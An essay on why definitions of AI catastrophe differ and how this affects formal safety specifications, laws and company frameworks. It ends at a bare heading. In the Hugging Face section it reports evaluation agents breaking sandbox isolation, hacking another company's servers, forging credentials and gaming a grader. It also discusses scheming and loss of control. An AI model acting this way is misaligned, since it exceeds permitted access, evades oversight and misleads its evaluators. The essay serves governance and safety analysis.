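# Disagreement over what counts as an AI catastrophe, and why safety specifications do not stay fixed

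## What a safety specification is and where catastrophe enters it

A safety specification states which outcomes an AI system must not bring about and how likely those outcomes are allowed to be. It can be a formula that a computer checks, a clause in a statute or a paragraph in a company's safety policy. Engineers routinely write specifications for aircraft, reactors and medical devices. Specifications for advanced AI are harder to write, partly because the systems work in open-ended settings and partly because catastrophes, the outcomes people most want to rule out, have no agreed definition. Stakeholders (governments, AI companies, researchers and the people whom AI systems affect) define catastrophe differently, and they change their definitions over time.

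The disagreement matters most when someone wants to prove that an AI system is safe, because a proof needs an exact statement of what is to be proved. The best-known proposal of this kind is guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* for a family of research programmes that several of them had been pursuing separately. Formal verification, the mathematical checking of software and hardware against a stated requirement, is much older, and Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) had already examined the obstacles to applying it to AI in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*.

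Dalrymple and colleagues start from the weakness of testing, which can show that a system is unsafe but gives little evidence that it is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of release. They use bridges to show what theory can add. About a quarter of bridges from the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better understanding of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. "Guaranteed safety by design" has since entered the mainstream of the field, at least as an aspiration, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes it among its research areas.

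### World model, specification, verifier

One of the three things a guaranteed safe system has besides the AI itself is a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Without one, a proof can only relate the AI's inputs to its outputs, while harm happens in the world outside the AI. Where nobody can forecast behaviour well, as with people, the model can list a range of possible behaviours, and the proof then has to hold for every one of them.

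The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, in the vocabulary of the world model. The verifier then checks whether the AI meets the specification. In the strongest version, it checks a certificate, which ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes as an efficiently checkable argument that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification. (ARIA is Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is a main funder of this work.) Certificates are attractive because checking one can be far easier than finding one. A powerful AI that nobody trusts or understands can find the certificate, and a small program that people do understand can check it.

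The basic guarantee fits on one line:

$$P_M(\text{outcome} \in C) \le e$$

In words, under world model *M*, the probability that the system brings about an outcome in the set *C* is at most *e*. *C* is the outcome set, which contains the outcomes that count as catastrophic. Its border often depends on a size threshold, such as a number of deaths or an amount of damage. The number *e* is the probability limit. Dalrymple and colleagues also mention a fuller version used in other industries, the societal risk curve, which sets a yearly frequency for accidents of each size. This is equivalent to specifying many pairs of *C* and *e*.

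### A grid controller, from wish to certificate

Suppose a grid operator wants a neural network to control batteries and power stations so that supply keeps up with demand. The operator's goal is "don't black out the country". A computer can't check that sentence, so engineers need something measurable, and the natural choice is the grid's frequency. Britain's grid runs at 50 hertz. When a large power station fails, the frequency drops, and if it drops far enough, protective equipment starts cutting customers off. According to Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2026 Authority Decision* (2026), a frequency event on 9 August 2019 affected more than a million customers.

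The operator needs a world model, and Britain's national system operator, NESO, already has one. NESO (2026) describes a model that traces frequency over time after a power imbalance, given the demand and the inertia of the system. Inertia is the energy in heavy spinning machines, which slows any change in frequency. In the textbook relation behind such models, the frequency starts to fall at a rate of 50 times the missing power, divided by twice the stored energy. If 1 gigawatt disappears while the machines hold 100 gigawatt-seconds, the rate is 50 × 1 / (2 × 100), or 0.25 hertz per second. At that rate, the frequency falls from 50 to 49 hertz in four seconds unless something reacts.

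Somebody has to choose *C* and *e*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *C* contains every course of events in which the frequency leaves the band from 49 to 51 hertz at any time during a year, and that *e* is 1 in 10,000. Using a band is realistic, since *Power System CBFs* (2026) describes a line of research that formalises grid safety as keeping the frequency at each connection point within a prescribed band.

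A certificate could then consist of a region *R* of grid states, with proofs that the grid starts inside *R*, that every state in *R* has a frequency within the band, and that from any state in *R*, the controller's response leads only to other states in *R* as long as no more than 1.5 gigawatts is missing in total. Together, these properties mean the frequency cannot leave the band unless the grid loses more than 1.5 gigawatts. If, under the world model *M*, the chance of such a loss within the year is 1 in 20,000, then the chance of an outcome in *C* is at most that. This is below *e*, so the controller passes.

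Finding *R* is the hard part. Engineers often build it from a Lyapunov function, a quantity resembling stored energy that never rises as the system runs, so if its value starts low, it stays low. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) applies this idea to a neural network that controls a small local grid. The method separates the network's nonlinear parts from its linear weights, bounds the nonlinear parts, derives stability conditions from those bounds and trains the network subject to those conditions. For larger systems, writing a proof by hand may be hopeless. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of the ARIA programme, Ammann uses the example of a neural network controlling a power grid, and bets on training another network to serve as the certificate.

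All of this is relative to the world model *M*, and small errors in *M* can greatly weaken the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property with a full proof over *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the chance of error is one in a million per second, this lower bound falls to about 92% after running the grid for a day, or 86,400 seconds. Even with a full proof, there could be up to about an 8% chance of failure in a single day, far above a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year. Models used in practice also have gaps. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025: independent review* found that the British risk assessment lacked detailed validation and used a simplified frequency model that may overlook local problems.

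### Why the proof cannot supply *C* or *e*

The band and the limit of 1 in 10,000 are premises of the grid proof, which would not justify them even with a perfect world model. The certificate established a bound of 1 in 20,000. An operator who requires 1 in 10,000 accepts the controller and a hospital that requires 1 in a million rejects it based on the same proof, and neither has made a mathematical mistake.

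The formula leaves the choice of *C* just as open. Every system passes if *C* is empty, while no system passes for any *e* below 1 if *C* contains every possible outcome, because its probability is then 1. The formula works equally well for any set in between.

The formal definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also leaves open which results are acceptable. A specification there assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of an AI's policy with a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system meets the definition if the result lies in "some permissible set", which Dalrymple and colleagues do not specify. Elsewhere they write that the specification should encode "societal risk criteria", ideally set through collective deliberation, which makes the choice a political one.

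No verifier will catch the consequences of choosing *C* badly. A controller can hold a grid at 50 hertz by disconnecting a city whenever supply runs short, and this counts as success under the band specification. Frequency is only a proxy for what people want, and a strong optimiser tends to find ways to satisfy a proxy without serving its purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this as a general difficulty with replacing a word like "harm" with something easier to measure.

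A bigger calculation that produced *C* and *e* would still depend on human choices. An economist might derive *e* by weighing the cost of blackouts against the cost of reserve power, but would have to assume a price for an hour without power, or for a death. Another option is to learn the specification from human judgements, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most sources of data do not single out one set of preferences, even when the data are unlimited. Someone also has to decide whose judgements to collect. According to Ammann, as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and those specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk.

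### Harm measured against doing nothing

In the grid example *C* contains bad events whatever their cause. A storm that flattens the transmission lines counts against the controller even if no controller could have helped. The ARIA programme describes specifications in a way that can avoid this. In Ammann's thesis they take the form of claims in probabilistic temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what stays true over time and with what probability, and of counterfactual queries, which compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, gave an example: put an upper bound on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have escaped harm had the AI done nothing. In the earlier notation:

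$$P_M(\text{harm if the AI acts, and no harm if it does nothing}) \le e$$

The comparison holds the storms and breakdowns fixed and varies only the AI's conduct. A hospital's power loss counts if the hospital would have kept its power with the controller idle, but not if the storm would have cut it off anyway.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a theoretical argument for this effort. It defines harm with causal models and shows that any definition based only on what actually happened must violate basic intuitions in some scenarios.

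The baseline also has to be chosen, though. For a grid controller, "doing nothing" might mean leaving the old control system running or leaving the grid with no control at all. An uncontrolled grid could collapse within minutes, so hardly anything the AI does would count as harm against that baseline. An AI that never acts also passes automatically, even when it could have stopped a disaster. Some people will find that right and others absurd. They disagree about what belongs in *C*, and the counterfactual formula makes that disagreement more precise but doesn't settle it.

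### Specifications in words

Laws and company safety policies are also specifications and involve the same two choices, though their definitions of catastrophe differ widely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template in which the chance that cybercriminals do economic damage of size *X* with the help of an AI system may rise by at most *Y* percentage points. *X* sets the boundary of the outcome set, and *Y* is the probability limit, expressed here as an increase over a baseline.

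Companies seldom define *C* or *e* in the formula. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment of company policies, scores every provider below 25% on defining risk tolerances. It gives as typical wording "severe", which leaves *C* open, and "acceptable", which leaves *e* open. Governments have not defined them either. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) put missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. The committee, a cross-party group of MPs, wants the Government to decide which risks society should accept, and to answer to Parliament for that decision.

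Vague wording is useful because people who disagree can still sign it. The problem comes later, when a system is acceptable under one reading but not another. AIGI's *gold standard risk tiers convening* (2025), from an AI governance group at Oxford, favours having the argument early, because defining an "unacceptable" level forces people to decide how much risk they will accept.

### Three ways a specification can be unstable

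A specification can change in its text, in the meaning of its words, or in the support it has. People call all three instability, but each affects a certificate differently.

Changes of text are the easiest to see, such as when a legislature amends a definition or a company publishes a new version of its policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* identifies revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific, and warns that without change logs outsiders cannot easily tell weakening from legitimate adaptation. When a formal specification changes, the old certificate remains valid if the new outcome set lies inside the old one and the new probability limit is no lower. If the set grows or the limit falls, the system may need a new proof.

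A specification's meaning can change while its text stays the same. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate, because there are cases in which people dispute whether someone has suffered any. As courts, engineers or the public settle such cases, the outcome set *C* changes. Formal language doesn't fully prevent this, since some of the specifications that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss refer to neural networks that have learned a human concept from examples. Retraining such a network can change *C* without changing the formula. The old certificate is still a valid proof, but of a statement about the old set. This is probably the most treacherous case, because the specification can change without anyone formally approving it.

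A specification has support if stakeholders still accept it. Each stakeholder has an acceptability threshold, the minimum it requires before accepting a system or policy, and that threshold can rise after an accident or fall as people grow used to a technology. The British grid is an example of support following the evidence only loosely. NESO proposed lowering the minimum inertia on the system. The independent review concluded that lower inertia may not raise the risk significantly, but that the evidence was not enough to reassure stakeholders fully. The industry's response was mixed. The full review (Ofgem, 2026) has a section headed "What is an acceptable level of risk?" A better frequency model would help establish what the risk is, but even if the operator validated every simulation, some companies could still want a lower risk.

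## How a definition of catastrophe is put together

SB 53, a Californian law of September 2025, is one of the few legal texts that put numbers on an AI catastrophe. The archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model (one trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations) will materially contribute to either of two harms. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

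- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the RAISE Act has the same definition as SB 53. Both laws describe the outcome set (*C* in the basic guarantee) in detail, but give the probability limit (*e*) only as "material".

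A definition of catastrophe has to specify which kinds of harm count, how large they must be, whether separate harms add up, how the model must be connected to them, what baseline to use and what to exclude. The definitions now in use differ on all of these choices.

### Kinds of harm and size thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy the company uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, defines "severe harm" in a footnote as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address lesser harms.

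OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. It also uses the term "severe harm", but includes risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property losses, from a single incident. If the Preparedness Framework's "thousands" of deaths means at least 2,000 and its "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, its threshold is at least 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for financial losses. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

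The higher bar may not last. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was replacing the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

The "severe" band of a harm scale from the British government's National Protective Security Authority falls between OpenAI's two thresholds. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes this band as 101 to 1,000 deaths, thousands of casualties or billions of pounds in economic damage from a single incident. The scale has several bands, so a disaster with 5,000 deaths presumably belongs in a higher one.

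Researchers who study threats to humanity as a whole set a much higher threshold. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population (more than 800 million people today) over a wide area and humanity can still recover. They count people affected, not deaths. One of their historical examples is the 1918 flu, which killed 50 to 100 million people, well under a tenth of those then alive. Some forecasters use the same fraction but count only deaths. Grey and Segerie classify disasters from which humanity never recovers separately, as existential risks.

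The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without a numerical threshold for harm. The term covers risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models that have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the products and companies that build on a model. This definition covers far more kinds of harm than the Californian one, but it gives companies much less guidance on whether a particular harm is large enough to count.

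### Incidents, causes and baselines

SB 53 and the British scale count only harm from a single incident, probably partly because an incident has a date and a list of victims. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", and a slow harm has no clear date of discovery. But the law doesn't define "incident", so a year of thefts by one AI agent could count as one incident or many. OpenAI's higher threshold doesn't require a single incident, so losses spread over years could reach it.

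Counting one model at a time raises a similar problem. Kasirzadeh (2024) points out in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* that several models could each stay below a threshold but together exceed it. Automation across many fields could also do catastrophic damage gradually, without any single system being dangerous.

Kasirzadeh was writing about Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, which covered only devastation that a model "directly caused". That leaves out cases such as an AI arms race that ends in a war. SB 53 requires only that the model "materially contribute", but it must do so in one of the three listed ways. The war would therefore still fall outside the definition unless, for example, a model had helped to build one of the weapons.

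The baseline determines how much of a harm to attribute to the AI. SB 53 excludes a risk if it comes from information that is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook to exclude a risk, but not a rival's chatbot. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline for one of its risk tiers for biological and chemical weapons. The tier is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out.

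A frozen baseline keeps small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of building a weapon by 10% relative to the previous model. Each increase looks small when a model is compared only with its predecessor, but after ten models the chance is 1.1¹⁰ times what it was, or about 2.6 times.

Other exclusions are plainly political. SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity, so a lawful military operation in which a model contributed to thousands of deaths would not count. A fall in share prices does not count as a loss of property either, as Gluck notes, so an AI-driven stock market crash could wipe out $300 billion without reaching California's threshold. OpenAI's term "economic damage" might well cover such a crash.

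### Six outcomes under six definitions

The table applies the definitions to six outcomes. Most of the definitions describe risks, not events, so "yes" means that a real chance of the outcome would be a risk of the defined kind. The verdicts are readings of the wording, and no court has tested them. They assume the following details:

- **Sixty deaths:** an unsupervised AI agent attacks a hospital's network and 60 patients die.
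- **Small frauds:** unsupervised agents steal $5 billion over a year, a little at a time.
- **Rigged election:** an AI-run manipulation campaign decides a national election in an EU country.
- **Slow loss of control:** over a decade, companies and ministries hand decisions to AI systems until nobody can redirect them or switch them off. Nobody dies.
- **Faulty update:** an AI coding tool, under ordinary supervision, writes an update that crashes computers worldwide and costs $3 billion.
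- **Hugging Face:** OpenAI's agents broke into this platform for sharing AI models in July 2026.

| Outcome | California and New York | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Governance Framework | British "severe" band | Grey and Segerie | EU "systemic risk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixty deaths | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Probably |
| Small frauds | Probably not | No | Probably not | No | No | Probably |
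| Rigged election | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Slow loss of control | No | No | Probably | No | Existential, if permanent | Probably |
| Faulty update | No | No | Unclear | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Hugging Face | No | No | Probably not | No | No | Unclear |

The definitions disagree about the sixty deaths mainly because they set different minimum numbers. Sixty is above 50 and below 101, and California's list includes unsupervised cyberattacks. OpenAI would have to treat the risk as severe under one of its documents but not the other. The EU's definition has no minimum number of deaths, but someone would have to show that the danger could spread beyond one hospital.

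The frauds total five times California's property threshold, and California's definition lists theft as one of the ways a catastrophe can happen, so whether they qualify depends on whether a court would treat a year of thefts as one incident. Grey and Segerie's definition is unclear about a different point, which is what counts as being "affected". If the agents took about $6 from each victim, they could rob a tenth of humanity for a total of $5 billion. Probably no one would call this a catastrophe on the scale of the 1918 flu. The table assumes fewer victims and larger sums.

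Whether the election counts as a catastrophe depends partly on which kinds of harm a definition includes. SB 53 counts only deaths, injuries and property loss, so no amount of election fraud would meet its threshold. The EU's definition covers harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. OpenAI's Governance Framework lists election interference under "harmful manipulation", though the company calls its approach exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. For Grey and Segerie, the size of the country matters. An election in India would affect more than a tenth of humanity, but harm confined to one country may not be widespread enough.

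Definitions of catastrophe differ in how they treat slow loss of control. In SB 53, evading control is a route to catastrophe but isn't itself a catastrophe. If no developer could switch off its models, the definition still would not be met unless more than 50 people were killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property was lost. The law does take some account of the danger, because losing control makes later deaths more foreseeable. OpenAI's Governance Framework comes closer to covering this case, since it defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Grey and Segerie would class permanent loss of control as existential, which is worse than catastrophic, so an engineer who copied only their "catastrophic" class into a specification would leave out the worst outcomes.

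The faulty update is the only one of the six that counts under the British scale but not under California's definition. Its cost exceeds both thresholds, but California also requires the harm to come about by one of a list of routes, and the tool did not help with a weapon, commit a crime or evade anyone's control. OpenAI's Governance Framework uses the same $1 billion figure without the list, but none of its four risk categories (cyber offence, weapons, manipulation and loss of control) clearly includes an honest mistake. The EU's definition covers only risks specific to the most capable models, and lawyers could dispute whether such a mistake qualifies.

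### The break-in at Hugging Face

The last row describes a real event. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it began in a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to leave each other messages and to reach the internet, and some searched other companies' systems for answers. About 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198.

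The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and gained full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents built on a second OpenAI model copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. The agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. Most of the agents had already found the answers they needed and kept going to satisfy a check that OpenAI's grading software didn't contain.

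Nobody died in the break-in, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests losses near $1 billion, so it was far too small to be a catastrophe under any definition in the table that has a number. But it involved both a cyberattack that no human directed and models that had evaded their developer's control, and SB 53 lists both as routes to catastrophe. OpenAI called the event a "warning shot", and people who want to prevent catastrophes would want to hear about it. Whether SB 53 required a report depends on a separate definition.

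Developers must report a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds require death, bodily injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk, and the break-in involved none of these. The fourth requires no injury and covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" is exempt. The break-in was arguably reportable under the fourth kind, because the agents forged administrator credentials, which looks like deception, and ExploitGym was meant to bring out hacking skill, not deceit towards OpenAI. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, not fool the company, or that the whole episode took place in an evaluation of hacking. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the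 First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, had warned that such a high bar for reporting might leave governments with too little information to address future harms.

An event can fall outside every numerical definition of catastrophe and still lead to a lawsuit. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state relies on its law against unfair and unlawful business practices, which sets no minimum number of deaths. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responded that it is working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faces it (*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, The Straits Times, 2026).

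### A safety case with no definition of severe harm

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was safe enough to use inside the company. The case concerned scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had basic awareness of its own situation. Its tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities and so could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.

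Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing this safety case and found that it never defined "severe harm". A related DeepMind paper described severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and deliberately left the threshold open. The paper counts the permanent destruction of humanity as severe, but not the crash of a self-driving car. DeepMind wrote that judging the cases in between "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" and belongs to society.

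That is a respectable position on who should set limits for everybody, but it doesn't work as part of a safety case, because "this model cannot cause severe harm" is neither true nor false until somebody defines severe harm. The reviewers likewise argued that as long as society has no consensus, the company has to state what scale of harm its case covers, or an outsider can't review it. They would expect a medical safety case to name specific patient outcomes and a car maker's to use a scale of injuries.

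They therefore wrote their own definition after looking at New York's law and the British scale. Under it, a single incident is severe if it causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. A verifier that applied this literally would not classify an incident with 5,000 deaths as severe unless it also met one of the other conditions. The upper limit on deaths makes sense on the British scale, which has higher bands, but not in a standalone definition. The review's appendix has the better wording, "greater than 100 fatalities".

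The choice of threshold also affects one of the review's main objections. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett and colleagues offered two counterexamples, neither of which involved stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the company more than $460 million.

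The CrowdStrike outage meets the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the Knight Capital loss doesn't, so only one of their two examples fits their own definition. The British losses from CrowdStrike are also far below the threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which is hundreds of billions of dollars. Under that threshold, DeepMind's assumption might hold, at least against these two cases. Two careful engineers could therefore disagree about whether the safety case holds only because they assume different values for a number the safety case doesn't state.

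### Where the numbers come from

Kasirzadeh objects that the existing thresholds have no clear justification. It is unclear why a catastrophe should start at 10,000 deaths rather than 100,000, or at hundreds of billions of dollars rather than hundreds of millions. Setting such thresholds also raises the question of who has the authority to put a value on human life. An unjustified threshold is also easy to manipulate, because a company that wants lighter rules can argue for a higher death threshold without having to rebut any case for the existing one. Kasirzadeh proposes international working groups of ethicists, economists, policymakers and AI researchers to find defensible thresholds and decide how often to review them.

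SB 53 opens with sixteen legislative findings, but none explains the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The same figures then appear in New York's law and in OpenAI's Governance Framework, which the company wrote to satisfy California. OpenAI's "thousands" of deaths and "hundreds of billions" of dollars also match the examples in Anthropic's 2023 policy. These documents may agree only because their drafters read each other's work, so their agreement is weak evidence that anyone has found the right number.

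If the casualties and the financial damage in each definition are meant to be equally bad, each definition implies a dollar value per person. SB 53 equates 50 dead or seriously injured people with $1 billion, or $20 million per person. OpenAI's higher threshold equates 2,000 people with $200 billion, or $100 million per person. The drafters may not have intended these values, but a verifier would still treat the two amounts in each definition as interchangeable. Neither text explains the fivefold difference.

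The best reply is that a rough number can still be enforced. Nobody can prove that 30 miles an hour is safe and 31 is not, yet a speed limit works because drivers know it and the police can measure it. Nobody can know or measure exactly where "severe" begins. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes a related case for explicit risk tolerances. Without them, a company sets its acceptable risk implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders have trouble scrutinising it. A stated tolerance also lets outsiders see when a company weakens its standards. This partly answers the worry about manipulation, because a company has to raise a stated threshold from 50 deaths to 5,000 in public, whereas it can stretch the meaning of "severe" without telling anyone.

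The comparison with speed limits is imperfect because a police officer measures a speed that a car has already reached, while a developer under SB 53 has to judge whether a model *might* contribute to 51 deaths, which no instrument can measure. California can enforce mostly the paperwork around the number. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to publish its safety framework, report an incident or follow its own rules, and the SaferAI researchers note that it is still legally unclear what violating one's own rules means. The reply is a good argument for having some number, but it does little to show that the number should be 50 and not 5,000, and that choice determines which risks a developer has to assess.

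California has planned for some of its numerical thresholds to become outdated. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer, which are based on computing power and revenue. This requirement does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

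## Who disagrees about catastrophe, and over what

People who argue about AI catastrophe disagree about values, meaning which outcomes are intolerable, and about facts, chiefly how likely those outcomes are. A civil rights lawyer and an engineer might accept the same forecasts but differ over whether mass discrimination by algorithms is a catastrophe. Two engineers might agree that extinction would be intolerable, yet one might think it a hundred times more likely than the other does. Only the dispute over values has to be settled before anyone can write a safety specification, because people choose which outcomes it covers and the maximum probability it allows, while the verifier calculates how likely those outcomes are.

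### What people want to rule out

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks the outcome to prevent is extinction. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his reasoning from a podcast interview. He argues that people recover from ordinary security failures and fix the software, but after an extinction nobody is left to try again. He also thinks that permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible, because it would require writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keeping it bug-free for a century or more. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces this worry to Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that the dominance of the machine was coming nearer.

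Other people draw the line at mass casualties, as California's legislators did. An advantage of this position is that people can hold it without believing in superintelligence. SCAI's *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, a statement from a Singapore conference on AI, points out that AI with dangerous abilities in a narrow field could already cause a catastrophe on the scale of a society. A forecaster can also doubt extinction and still fear mass death. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2023 forecasting study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, a sceptic with the pseudonym "Blake" gave a 0.2% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, but a 1.5% chance that it kills at least 60% of humanity within some five-year period. Blake mentioned several possible routes, including an engineered virus and a nuclear war that starts because AI has upset the balance of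 power.

Humans could lose control slowly, without a virus or a war. Kasirzadeh's warning about the gradual effects of automation is one version of this fear. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, summarise a related argument that ordinary people have some power today because economies, states and cultures need their labour, thinking and consent. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere and voters can remove a government. As AI takes over the work, the people who run things have less reason to care about these pressures. The argument is strong because it doesn't require an AI that lies or rebels. It also poses a problem for certificates, because every system could meet its own specification while the combined effect was disastrous. SCAI gives the similar example of a widespread and irreversible addiction to a technology that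 no single organisation is responsible for developing.

Another group says that the catastrophe has already started. At the British AI safety summit in November 2023, Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, spoke of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" Wang sets this beside the work of Virginia Eubanks, who describes a "digital poorhouse" in which automated systems discriminate against women and racial minorities. These harms occur when the systems are working normally, so nobody has to forecast them. Wang also draws on Lucy Suchman, who observes that talk about AI tends to assume a universal human subject. Talk of "humanity" sounds impartial even when a system that looks beneficial in general makes life worse for people who already had the least say. Someone who reserves the word "catastrophe" for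 extinction can accept all of these facts and still not call them a catastrophe.

Concentrated power worries people in both the injustice camp and the loss-of-control camp. The investor Ray Dalio thinks automation will be beneficial on average but will create dangerous inequality that won't correct itself, and he wants governments to treat it as an emergency. The most extreme fear is of a regime that, like extinction, could never be reversed, because the people who wanted to remove it would have lost the means to do so.

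Techno-optimists focus on the harm of going without AI. The investor Marc Andreessen has argued that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that it could have prevented. On this view, patients who die waiting for a medicine that arrives ten years late count as much as the victims of an accident. The guarantee in its usual form ignores these patients, since an idle system satisfies it. If their deaths are included, it can become impossible to satisfy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that running a system carries a 1% chance of a pandemic, and leaving it off carries a 5% chance of missing a treatment that would have saved just as many people. With both outcomes in *C* and a limit of 0.5%, running the system fails and so does leaving it off. Somebody then has to compare the two losses, which a pass-or-fail test doesn't do.

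### One word for all of it

People in these groups all say they want AI to be safe. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a loosely shared idea that lets communities work together without agreeing on a definition. President Biden's executive order on AI put civil rights, disrupted labour markets, biosecurity and foreign model training under the same heading. Wang compares the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which was concerned with discrimination and ineffective systems, with SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill concerned with mass casualties and huge financial losses. The drawback of such a loose idea of safety is that a model could be safe under either document and unsafe under the other.

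Wang thinks it is healthy to recognise that the meaning is contested, because terms like "catastrophic risk" can serve particular commercial and political interests and shut down debate. That is a fair point about politics, but a verifier needs one set *C*, and a coalition that has agreed only on a word will discover its disagreement when it tries to define that set.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose a broad definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. Many researchers would say they already accept this. In practice, the paper argues, the field leans towards catastrophic risks from future systems and treats bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. Where the field draws its boundary influences who gets funding and which experts governments listen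 to. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would rather judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits.

The broad definition works better for defining a research field than for defining an outcome set. A chatbot with a hundred million users will mislead or insult somebody every day, so if *C* includes every such harm, the chatbot will fail at any useful limit. A specification could use several outcome sets with different limits, perhaps one in a thousand for some harms and one in a billion for others. Somebody would still have to decide which harms get the strict limit, and that would reopen the disagreement over what counts as a catastrophe. The broad definition does help to decide who should take part in that discussion.

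### Values go in and probabilities come out

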